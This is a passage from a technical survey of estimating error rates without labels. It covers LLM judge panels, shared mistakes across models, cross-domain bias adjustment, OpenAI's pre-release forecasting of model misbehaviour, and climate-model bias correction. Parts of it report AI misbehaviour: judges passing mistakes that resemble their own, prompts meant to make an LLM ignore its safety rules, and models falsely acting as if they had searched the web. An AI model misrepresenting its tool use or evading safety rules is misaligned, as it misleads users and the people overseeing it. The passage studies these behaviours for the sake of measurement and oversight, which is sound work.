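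$$c_{jk}=J_jJ_k\,\theta(1-\theta).$$

Doing the same for all three judges gives the third moment

$$T=J_1J_2J_3\,\theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta).$$

An analyst can compute the covariances and $T$ from the verdicts alone. Suppose the judges have $J$ values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and 30% of the answers are right. Then $\theta(1-\theta)=0.21$, the covariances are 0.0882, 0.1008 and 0.1176, and $T=0.0282$. To go back from these four numbers to the true rate, square $T$ and divide by the product of the covariances, which cancels the $J$ values:

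$$\frac{T^2}{c_{12}c_{13}c_{23}}=\frac{(1-2\theta)^2}{\theta(1-\theta)}=\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}-4.$$

The left side is 0.76, so $\theta(1-\theta)=1/4.76=0.21$, and $\theta$ is either 0.3 or 0.7. Because $T$ is positive, fewer than half of the answers are right, so the true rate is 30%.

The same numbers give each judge's quality. For the first judge,

$$J_1=\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}c_{13}}{\theta(1-\theta)\,c_{23}}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0882\times 0.1008}{0.21\times 0.1176}}=0.6.$$

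If this judge passes 38% of the answers, it passes $0.38-0.3\times 0.6=20\%$ of the wrong ones, so its specificity and sensitivity are both 0.8.

The sign of $T$ distinguishes 30% from 70% only if every judge is better than chance. Three judges that systematically pass wrong answers and reject right ones could produce the same verdicts when 70% of the answers are right as better-than-chance judges would when 30% are right. The sign is also hard to estimate when the judges are weak. If all three had a $J$ of 0.3, $T$ would be 0.0023. With 1,000 answers and pass rates near 50%, its standard error would be about 0.004, so the data might not show whether the true rate is above or below half.

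Two judges aren't enough in general, because they give only two pass rates and one covariance for five unknowns. Three judges give seven numbers, which is just enough to calculate the seven unknowns (the true rate, three sensitivities and three specificities), but not enough to also test whether the judges' mistakes are independent.

The idea predates language models. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that uses the EM algorithm to estimate several observers' error rates without knowing the correct answers. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests can be enough if doctors use both in two populations with different rates of the disease. Their method also requires the tests to make independent mistakes and to have the same error rates in both populations, which is the transport assumption from the previous section.

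### What happens when the judges share their mistakes

Imagine that 30% of the answers are right and another 14% contain a plausible mistake that fools all three judges. The judges grade everything else correctly. They always agree and pass 44% of the answers, so the calculation above estimates that the judges are perfect and that 44% of the answers are right. Each judge's specificity is really 80%, because it passes 14 of every 70 wrong answers. Adding a fourth or fifth judge that makes the same errors wouldn't change these estimates.

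Asking one judge repeatedly is the clearest case of shared mistakes. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per answer from each of seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, under three prompts. Human labels supplied the correct verdicts. If two verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ verdicts carry as much information as

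$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the part of the data where about half of the answers were right, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.1 and 1.8.

Zhang and Martinez then applied the standard method, which treats the ten verdicts as independent. In all 42 settings, its 95% interval for the share of wrong answers that the judge passed did not contain the value from human labels. It also underestimated the judge's total error rate in every setting, because it counts consistency as evidence of accuracy. They propose a model with an extra parameter for the correlation between verdicts, which in general requires at least five verdicts per answer. On the balanced data, its intervals for the true rate and the false-pass rate contained the right value 90% of the time. This large improvement depends on the extra parameter describing the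 correlation correctly.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Using judges from different companies should help, though probably less than one would hope. On a question with four options, two models that pick wrong options at random would choose the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models agree when both are wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time on one benchmark, HELM. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those, although neither company has publicly described a link between the two models. In general, errors were more strongly correlated between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models.

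Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Raw agreement can't show this, since two accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

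$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and are independent, their expected agreement is $c_{\text{exp}}=0.8\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.2/3=65.3\%$. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, $\kappa$ is 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than expected. The full version of $\kappa$ uses the models' probabilities instead of only their chosen answers. Calculating $c_{\text{exp}}$ requires each model's accuracy, so users can compute $\kappa$ on source data but not on unlabelled target data.

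Similarity also affects how judges grade. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after adjusting for the graded model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The most likely reason is that a judge tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. A panel of judges that resemble the graded model could therefore all pass the same wrong answers.

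*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The 87% is more direct evidence of shared mistakes than the vote's lower score, because a vote that includes weak models can score below the best model even if their errors are independent.

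Rising agreement between models doesn't by itself prove that shared mistakes are becoming more common. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that a measure of excess agreement rose from 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. But the models' agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, and the study compared models with readers, not with correct answers.

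A user who has old labelled data can test independence on it by splitting the old answers into right and wrong ones and computing the covariance between two judges' verdicts within each group. If the judges' mistakes are independent, both covariances are zero, apart from chance. In the example with plausible mistakes, the covariance among wrong answers would be $0.2\times 0.8=0.16$. The result may not hold for the new data, where plausible mistakes could be more or less common.

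### A range that allows for dependence

In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the three judges' mistakes became more similar. Human labels for a random 10% of the runs kept the error below 1 point. Real judges may be more dependent on each other than the simulated ones. Dependence between judges was at most 0.23 in the simulation, but 0.41 to 0.70 in the previous section's analysis of web-browsing agents, which measured it within groups of runs with the same outcome and similar length. It isn't clear that the two figures use the same scale. Two of the judges in the web-browsing analysis also ran on the same underlying model.

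They propose reporting a range of true rates instead of a single one. Let $M$ be the four observed moments (three covariances and $T$), $F(\theta,J)$ the moments that independent judges would produce, and $\Gamma$ a limit on how far dependence could have moved each moment. The sensitivity set contains every true rate that could have produced the data within that limit:

$$I_\Gamma=\{\theta:\ |M-F(\theta,J)|\le\Gamma\ \text{ for some possible } J\}.$$

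In the example with a true rate of 30%, suppose dependence could have changed each covariance by up to 0.01 and $T$ by up to 0.005. The set then runs from about 24% to 35%. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the true rate was 52.5% and the estimate that assumed independence was 50.2%. The set ran from 41.3% to 59.7% when $\Gamma$ matched the simulated dependence, and from 45.7% to 54.7% when $\Gamma$ was half that value.

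$\Gamma$ can't be estimated from the verdicts, because three judges don't provide enough information to do so. It has to come from another source, such as human labels, tests in which someone alters the answers and watches how the verdicts change, or a range of values chosen before seeing the data. If there is no good basis for choosing $\Gamma$, Ameur and colleagues advise showing how the resulting range widens as $\Gamma$ increases, and not declaring any agent better than another on the basis of the panel alone.

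## Learning the likely error from earlier periods and domains

Each method so far relies on one relationship, such as a judge's sensitivity, staying the same in the target data. An organisation with correct answers for several earlier periods or domains can instead measure how far off its estimate was in each, whatever the reason, and assume that the next error will be of a similar size.

*Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026) uses this idea to construct an interval. For each past domain, the method needs only the proxy's estimate, the true estimate and their sampling errors, so a company that kept these figures can use it even after deleting the individual records.

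### The typical gap and its spread

Suppose a publisher uses a classifier to estimate the share of reader comments that are toxic. Moderators have labelled 1,000 comments from each of five newspapers, and the classifier's estimate was too high at all five, by 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3 percentage points. At a sixth newspaper, where nobody has labelled any comments, the classifier flags 12% of about 1,000 comments.

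Let $\theta_k$ be the true rate in domain $k$ and $\theta_k^*$ the rate that the proxy would give with unlimited cases. The random-effects model treats the gap between them as a random draw for each domain:

$$\theta_k^*-\theta_k\sim\mathcal{N}(\rho,\gamma^2).$$

Here $\rho$ is the typical gap and $\gamma$ is how much the gap varies between domains. An observed gap $d_k$ also contains sampling noise, with variance $\sigma_k^2$. If the classifier and the moderators disagree about 5% of 1,000 comments, that variance is about 0.5, in squared percentage points. With $m$ labelled domains, the estimates are

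$$\hat\rho=\frac1m\sum_k d_k,\qquad \hat\gamma^2=\frac1m\sum_k(d_k-\hat\rho)^2-\frac1m\sum_k\sigma_k^2.$$

The last term is there because the observed gaps would scatter a little even if the true gap were the same everywhere. In the example, the mean gap is 3 points and the average squared deviation from it is 2, so $\hat\gamma^2=2-0.5=1.5$. (If the result is negative, the method uses zero.)

The estimate for the new domain is the proxy's figure minus the mean gap. Its interval combines the proxy's own sampling variance $\sigma_T^2$ with the variance between domains:

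$$\hat\theta_T^*-\hat\rho\pm1.96\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\hat\gamma^2}=12-3\pm1.96\sqrt{1+1.5}=9\pm3.1.$$

The usual interval around the raw figure would be $12\pm2.0$, which doesn't include 9%. The difference estimator also subtracts the mean gap, using a single reference set. The new part is $\hat\gamma^2$, which requires several domains because you can't estimate how much gaps vary from only one.

The publisher could also first correct each newspaper's figure for the classifier's known error rates, then apply the same calculation to the gaps that remain. If the first correction works, those gaps vary no more than expected from sampling noise, so $\hat\gamma^2$ is close to zero and the interval hardly widens.

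The 95% is an average across domains. If the sixth newspaper is a random draw from the same population as the first five, the interval should contain its true rate 95% of the time. That coverage isn't guaranteed for any particular newspaper, because its gap could be unlike any of the others.

### Why five domains are too few

The interval assumes that the mean gap of 3 points and the spread of 1.2 points are known exactly, but both are estimated from five gaps. If the gaps follow a bell curve, these five are compatible with a true spread between domains of 0.6 to 4.5 points.

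The formula also tends to underestimate the spread, because it measures deviations from the mean of the same five gaps. Dividing the squared deviations by four instead of five removes this bias and raises $\hat\gamma^2$ from 1.5 to 2.0. The uncertainty in the mean gap adds another 0.5, so the two corrections together raise the total variance from 2.5 to 3.5. With a multiplier suited to so few domains, the margin grows from 3.1 points to roughly 5.

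For small numbers of domains, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues recommend a domain bootstrap, which repeats three steps many times:

1. Draw five gaps from the original five at random, with repeats allowed (for example 4, 4, 1, 3 and 2).
2. Compute the mean gap and $\hat\gamma^2$ from this new set.
3. Draw a possible true rate from a bell curve centred on 12 minus the new mean gap, with variance $1+\hat\gamma^2$.

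The interval contains the middle 95% of these possible rates. In simulations with four labelled domains and severe bias, the ordinary interval in some cases contained the true rate less often than it should have, and the bootstrap reduced this problem.

But the bootstrap makes almost no difference in the newspaper example. The mean of the redrawn gaps varies with a variance of 0.4, which should widen the interval. However, sets with repeats are less spread out, which lowers the average $\hat\gamma^2$ by almost exactly 0.4. The total variance is therefore still about 2.5 and the margin still about 3.1 points. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap doesn't make up for having too few domains.

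The order of the gaps also matters when the domains are periods. If the five gaps had been 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points in successive years, the method would give the same $9\pm3.1$, but a reader would expect the next gap to be about 6. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues offer a version that gives recent periods more weight. If each year gets twice the weight of the year before, the mean gap rises from 3.0 to 4.2 points, which is closer to 6. But an average can't exceed the largest past gap, so this version can't follow a bias that keeps growing outside the observed conditions. The weights also reduce the effective number of domains from 5 to 2.8.

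### When more cases stop helping

If the sixth newspaper had a million comments instead of 1,000, the sampling error in the 12% would almost disappear, but the margin would fall only from 3.1 to 2.4 points, because $1.96\hat\gamma$ would remain.

Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation with 100 to 50,000 cases per domain. The chance of a positive answer depended on how many of four inputs exceeded a threshold. They created concept shift by varying this threshold across domains, while the proxy always used the same threshold. They compared the raw proxy, the difference estimator, and the difference estimator with exact density-ratio weights, each with and without the adjustment.

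Without the adjustment, the raw proxy's intervals contained the true rate too rarely in every setting. The difference estimator did better with few cases, but its coverage fell as the number of cases grew, because the interval narrowed around a biased estimate. The weighted version worked well as long as only the inputs shifted. With the adjustment, coverage was much more stable. The adjusted intervals stopped shrinking once the bias was larger than the sampling error, and under strong concept shift they were about equally long for all three estimators.

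The simulation favoured the adjustment in one respect. The thresholds of the labelled domains varied at random around zero, while the target's threshold was always exactly zero. The target's concept shift was therefore never an outlier, although a real target's can be.

### Leaving out whole domains

An organisation can test a correction on its own past data by hiding some of the answers. The usual method is to pool all the labelled cases and hide the answers for a random half, but this gives a misleading result here. In the newspaper example, each half would contain 500 comments from each newspaper. The mean gap would be about 3 points in both halves, and chance would typically make the two means differ by only 0.6 points. With more comments, the difference would be smaller still, and the correction would look almost perfect.

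Leave-one-domain-out testing hides all of one newspaper's answers and predicts its gap from the average gap of the other four. For the newspaper with a gap of 5 points, the others average 2.5, so the prediction is off by 2.5 points. Repeating this for all five newspapers gives a root-mean-square error of 1.8 points. This is the relevant figure for the sixth newspaper, because its gap must also be predicted from other newspapers.

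Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the choice of test data can affect a classifier's score. Using prompts from 18 datasets, he trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts, such as attempts to make an LLM ignore its safety rules, from the LLM's internal activations. For one model, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts and 0.912 when they came from datasets left out of training. For the four models in the main comparison, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

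Accuracy fell on datasets absent from training partly because many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to get the answer right. Another classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But accuracy also fell, by an average of 12.5 points, on five datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt.

Fomin tested classifiers, not estimates of their error, but an estimator can use the same clues. If an estimator has already seen labelled cases from a hospital, it can learn that hospital's error rate without learning anything that applies to a new hospital. A domain held out for testing should therefore be left out of every step before the test, including the choice of thresholds and inputs. When the domains are periods, a fair test also uses only earlier periods to predict later ones.

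### Why overlap is weaker evidence than coverage

Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues ran a leave-one-domain-out test on Civil Comments, a collection of news-article comments that people labeled for toxicity. They treated 25 publications as domains and used a text classifier's scores as the proxy. For each publication, they checked whether the proxy's interval overlapped the interval from the human labels.

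| Data and method | Share of intervals that overlap | Average width relative to the human-label interval |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, raw proxy | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Civil Comments, adjusted | 0.96 | 1.3 |
| Long-term experiments, raw proxy | 0.68 | 1.2 |
| Long-term experiments, adjusted | 1.00 | 2.9 |

The last two rows come from controlled experiments in which the proxy was a prediction of each treatment's long-term effect. In both applications, the adjusted intervals were wider than those from the correct labels. For Civil Comments, having people label the same comments would therefore have given a more precise answer.

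Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Even in the labelled publications, human labels on a sample only estimate the true rate, so Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues instead checked whether the proxy's interval overlapped with the human-label interval, which is easier to achieve. Suppose the human labels give $20\pm6\%$ and the proxy gives $12\pm3\%$. The intervals overlap between 14% and 15%, so this counts as a success, even though the proxy's interval excludes 20%, the best estimate available. The smallest publication had 13 comments, and its human-label interval must be so wide that almost any interval would overlap with it.

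Two correct and independent 95% intervals of similar width overlap more than 99% of the time, so an overlap of 96% is not equivalent to a coverage of 95%. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and every publication has intervals of the average width, an overlap of 64% corresponds to a coverage of roughly 25%, and 96% to roughly 80%. The adjustment clearly helped, but the test doesn't show that its intervals reach 95% coverage. Each of the 25 publications also changes the overlap rate by 4 points.

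Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues rightly describe the overlap rate as a necessary check. A low rate shows that something is wrong, but a high rate may only mean that the intervals are wide.

### Predicting accuracy from the features of a dataset

The random-effects model predicts the same typical gap for every new domain. If the gap depends on something measurable, such as how much the new inputs differ from earlier ones, a regression could predict it more precisely. Each observation in this regression is a whole dataset, with summary statistics of its inputs as the features and the model's accuracy as the value to predict.

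In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) introduced this approach for images. They had far too few real datasets for a regression, so they made thousands of artificial ones. They took labelled images, replaced the backgrounds and applied three of six changes, such as rotation or a different brightness. The labels stayed correct, so Deng and Zheng could measure the classifier's accuracy on each artificial dataset.

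In the simplest version, the only feature was the Fréchet distance between the training images and the new ones. It compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the features inside the network:

$$\text{FD}=\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_T-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_T)^{1/2}\right).$$

With a single feature, the Fréchet distance (FD) is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean moves from 0 to 2 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, the distance is $4+0.25=4.25$. If the line fitted to the artificial datasets were $95-8\times\text{FD}$ (invented numbers), the predicted accuracy would be 61%.

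On the artificial datasets, distance and accuracy had a rank correlation of about $-0.91$. The table shows how well the line predicted accuracy on real datasets. The first two datasets contain digits (house numbers and scanned handwriting), and the other two contain photographs of objects. The last column gives a simple confidence-based estimate, the share of predictions with more than 70% confidence.

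| Test data | True accuracy | Prediction from distance | Share above 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 10.1% |
| USPS (scanned digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 43.6% |
| Pascal | 86.1% | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| Caltech | 93.4% | 79.8% | 93.3% |

The prediction is close for two datasets and about 14 points too low for the others. A basic weakness of using distance is that it measures how different the new images are but not whether they are harder to classify. The line predicts lower accuracy for Caltech than for Pascal, so the Caltech photographs must be further from the training images, but the classifier was more accurate on them. All the artificial changes made the images different in similar ways, so the regression had little data on other kinds of difference.

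A regression of this kind also works for only one classifier. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, propose a version called MetaEvaluator that carries over to new models. They apply it to image classification and to text-to-SQL, in which a model translates a question into a database query. The estimated accuracy is

$$\hat A=g_\theta(D,c_m),$$

where $D$ contains three measures of the distance between the model's training data and the target data, and $c_m$ is a list of numbers that describes model $m$. The function $g_\theta$, a small neural network, is the same for every model. The method has three stages:

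1. Measure the accuracy of many reference models on thousands of labelled datasets. Alternate between adjusting each model's $c_m$ and adjusting the shared function.
2. For a new model, measure its accuracy on some of these labelled datasets and adjust only its own $c_m$, which takes a few steps.
3. Compute the distances for the unlabelled target data and apply the function.

The method needs no labels for the target data, but it needs labelled data for the same task. Pham and colleagues generated 3.4 million synthetic database questions and 2.5 million synthetic images for this purpose, at an estimated cost of under $1,000. Assessing a new model then takes one or two minutes.

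MetaEvaluator's average error was 3.7 percentage points for text-to-SQL and 3.8 for images. The other methods compared were off by 9.6 to 17.7 points, including average thresholded confidence (ATC) at about 17.5. A baseline that averaged the new model's accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets was off by about 10 points. For models that return only text, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, MetaEvaluator's average error was 4.7 points.

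These are large improvements, but the test was probably easier than a real deployment. Pham and colleagues randomly split their synthetic data into training and validation sets, so the validation set contained no new kind of shift. They also generated the synthetic images from examples of the classes in existing image benchmarks. For text-to-SQL, they imitated the noise in the BIRD benchmark, which was also one of the targets.

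The error depends on this kind of familiarity. In the paper's own robustness test, the average error was 3.1 points when the reference models covered at least three-quarters of the test models' architectures, and 7.5 points when they covered less than a quarter. Reducing the variety of the synthetic data to a quarter or less raised the error to 6.8 points. An organisation considering the method should leave out whole families of models and whole sources of data, then see whether the error stays low enough to be useful.

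### Forecasting misbehaviour before a model's release

AI developers face a similar problem before every release. They know how often earlier models misbehaved in real use, and they want to know how often the next one will. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) made such forecasts and compared them with the rates after release. It builds on work OpenAI published in December 2025 and uses refined versions of that work's categories of misaligned behaviour.

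The researchers took conversations from the previous model's deployment, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about having used a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

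The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved their simulation and registered new ones six weeks later. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, so the final forecasts were blind, although some were registered after the release.

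Across 60 combinations of release and category, the forecasts and the later rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and a forecast can correlate highly just by getting the order of the categories roughly right. The 60 combinations also come from only three releases.

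Assuming that nothing will change is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better ($p=0.66$). The median error, calculated from the published rates, was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. The simulation did better where the rate changed substantially, and was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where it rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

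The simulation also predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. When the change was by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the existing tests in 7. But a developer doesn't know in advance which changes will be large. Over all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

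The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced such errors by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well. Let $r$ be the rate in real use, $r_{\text{new}}$ the simulated rate on the new conversations and $r_{\text{old}}$ the simulated rate on the old ones. Then

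$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r}=\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r}\times\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}}.$$

The first factor on the right measures how unrealistic the simulation is, and the second measures how much the conversations have changed. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without the error from the simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software in real use. They have since fixed the mismatch.

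An error that comes from the simulation might recur with every release, and past gaps could then correct it. Harassment is an encouraging example:

| Release | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Actual rate | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.74 |

Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of the first two ratios gives 68.3, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original 36.5. Williams and colleagues didn't make this correction, but their published figures are enough to calculate it for nine categories. It makes the GPT-5.4 forecast better in four of them and worse in five. For violent wrongdoing, where the original forecast was exactly right at 15.9, the corrected one would be 42.9. The two earlier ratios for that category were 1.4 and 4.0, so their average predicted the third poorly.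 Two past releases are too few to show which errors recur.

Outside evaluators generally can't see recent private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to choose between two similar models.

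The "actual" rates are also a proxy, because the same LLM graded both the simulated and the real replies. Even a very good grader can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it will report 10 cases per 100,000 when there are none, and half of the 20 categories had reported rates below 25 per 100,000. These false alarms would appear in both the forecast and the later measurement, so the two could agree closely while both were mostly wrong.

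## Extrapolating a measured bias: weather and climate models

Climate scientists can compare a model's temperatures for 1970–1999 with thermometer readings, but there are no readings yet for 2070–2099. People who plan flood defences need figures for the later period, so they usually measure the model's bias in past decades and subtract it from the projection. Weather forecasters have made similar corrections since the early 1970s, but they can check them within days, and the climate hardly changes in that time. A climate projection takes decades to check, and by then the world will probably be warmer than in any period observed so far.

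Subtracting a past bias assumes that the bias stays constant as the climate changes. This assumption is stricter than that of the random-effects model in the previous section, which allows the gap to vary.

### Mean correction, the delta method and quantile mapping

Teutschbein and Seibert (2013), in *Is bias correction of regional climate model (RCM) simulations possible*, compared the methods that hydrologists use most. Let $\bar O$ be the observed average in the past, and let $\bar M_P$ and $\bar M_F$ be the model's averages for the past and the future. Mean correction subtracts the past bias from every future model value $M_t$:

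$$\hat O_t=M_t-(\bar M_P-\bar O).$$

The delta method starts from the past observations $O_t$ and adds the change that the model predicts:

$$\hat O_t=O_t+(\bar M_F-\bar M_P).$$

Suppose the observed average is 10 degrees, and the model gives 11.5 for the past and 15.1 for the future. Mean correction gives a future average of $15.1-1.5=13.6$ degrees, and the delta method gives $10+3.6=13.6$. The averages always match, but mean correction keeps the model's sequence of days, whereas the delta method repeats the observed days with 3.6 degrees added to each. If the model predicts that summers will become more variable, the delta method leaves that out. For precipitation, both methods usually use ratios instead of differences, so if a model produces 20% too much rain, mean correction divides its rainfall by 1.2.

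Quantile mapping, which Teutschbein and Seibert call distribution mapping, applies a different correction to cold, average and hot days. Let $F_M(x)$ be the share of the model's past days below $x$, and let $F_O$ be the same for the observations. The corrected value is

$$\hat O_t=F_O^{-1}\left(F_M(M_t)\right).$$

If 95% of the model's past days were below 30 degrees and 95% of the observed days were below 27, a model value of 30 becomes 27.

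The formula cannot return a value outside the observed range, so it can never predict a new record. Suppose the hottest past day was 36 degrees in the model and 33 in the observations. A future model day of 38 degrees is hotter than 100% of the past model days, so the formula returns the observed maximum, 33. It also returns 33 for a day of 40 degrees. A common solution is to apply the correction from the top of the range to all hotter days. Subtracting 3 degrees turns 38 into 35 and 40 into 37, but there are no past days that hot to check whether 3 degrees is still the right correction.

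Another solution is to fit a smooth curve to each set of temperatures. With two bell curves, quantile mapping becomes

$$\hat O_t=\mu_O+\frac{\sigma_O}{\sigma_M}(M_t-\mu_M),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the past means and standard deviations. This works at any temperature, but it also changes the predicted warming. If daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 degrees in the model and 3 in the observations, the formula reduces 3.6 degrees of warming to 2.7. That's an improvement only if whatever makes the model's days too variable also exaggerates its response to greenhouse gases.

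*Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling* (Maraun, 2013) shows that quantile mapping is also not a feasible way to get daily local rainfall from a much coarser model. For example, a model's average rainfall for a square 25 kilometres across doesn't determine which valley got the rain, but quantile mapping puts the wettest day at every rain gauge in the square on the same date as the square's wettest day.

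### What a constant correction leaves behind

Suppose a model is 1.5 degrees too warm today, and its bias grows by 0.2 degrees for each degree of real warming. After three degrees of warming, the bias and the error left by a constant correction are

$$1.5+0.2\times 3=2.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2.1-1.5=0.6.$$

When the true average temperature rises from 10 to 13 degrees, the average in the model from the first example rises from 11.5 to 15.1. Subtracting the constant offset of 1.5 degrees gives a corrected figure of 13.6, which is still 0.6 degrees too high because the model warms by 1.2 degrees for every degree of real warming.

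In general, the error left after correction equals the change in the bias. Maraun (2012), in *Nonstationarities of regional climate model biases in European seasonal mean temperature*, points out that a correction can therefore help even when the bias changes a lot, and does harm only if the future bias falls below half the past one or changes sign. If the bias of 1.5 degrees shrank by 0.3 per degree of warming, it would be 0.6 after three degrees. The corrected projection would then be 0.9 degrees too cold, while the uncorrected one would be only 0.6 degrees too warm.

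A scientist could also measure how the bias grows with warming and extrapolate that growth, but the result may be too uncertain to show whether the bias grows at all. Suppose she compares 20 cool years with 20 warm ones, one degree apart, and each group's average bias has a standard error of 0.1 degrees. The growth per degree then has a standard error of 0.14 degrees, which becomes 0.42 over three degrees of warming. Her estimate of the growth over those three degrees would be $0.6\pm0.8$ degrees, where the range is about two standard errors either way.

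### Fitting on cold years and testing on warm ones

Teutschbein and Seibert used observations from five Swedish river catchments and simulations by 15 regional climate models, which cover one part of the world in detail. A reconstruction of the weather from 1961 to 2000 supplied the conditions at the edges of the region, so each simulated year corresponds to a real one. They split the years into the 20 coldest and the 20 warmest, fitted each correction on one half and tested it on the other. For precipitation, they did the same with dry and wet years. The halves differed by 0.9 to 1.7 degrees in temperature and by 6% to 30% in precipitation, which is similar to the changes projected for Sweden by the middle of this century.

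The table gives the mean absolute error in seasonal temperature, in degrees, for corrections fitted on cold years and tested on warm ones. Each figure is an average of the published values for the five catchments.

| Season | No correction | Mean correction | Delta method | Quantile mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| Spring | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Summer | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
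| Autumn | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

All three methods helped a lot in spring and summer. In winter, mean correction cut the error in the coldest catchment from 3.7 to 1.5 degrees but increased it in the other four, in one case from 0.3 to 1.5. Quantile mapping halved the average winter error but made the estimate worse in two catchments.

The results for precipitation were less encouraging. Averaged over all seasons and catchments, quantile mapping reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.18 millimetres a day, and mean correction reduced it to 0.19. In autumn, when the uncorrected models already had small errors, both methods made the average error larger. Quantile mapping did worse than no correction in 6 of the 20 combinations of season and catchment, although the difference was negligible in one of them.

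Teutschbein and Seibert recommend quantile mapping and question the two simpler methods for climate projections. Their results for seasonal averages support this only for winter temperatures. The stronger evidence comes from their other measures, such as the spread of daily temperatures and the frequency of wet days. Correcting the mean doesn't adjust these. Their results also show why a good fit to past data can mislead. The delta method matches the fitting years perfectly because it starts from the observations, yet its error grew the most in the test years.

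A referee objected that sorting the years can create a change in bias where none exists. *Review of "Is bias correction of Regional Climate Model (RCM) simulations possible"* (2013) describes a model that has no long-term bias at any point, but whose temperatures vary only half as much from year to year as real ones. Suppose the cold years average 9 degrees and the warm years 11. The model gives 9.5 and 10.5, so it seems half a degree too warm in the cold years. Subtracting that half degree from the warm years gives 10, which doubles their error from 0.5 to 1 degree.

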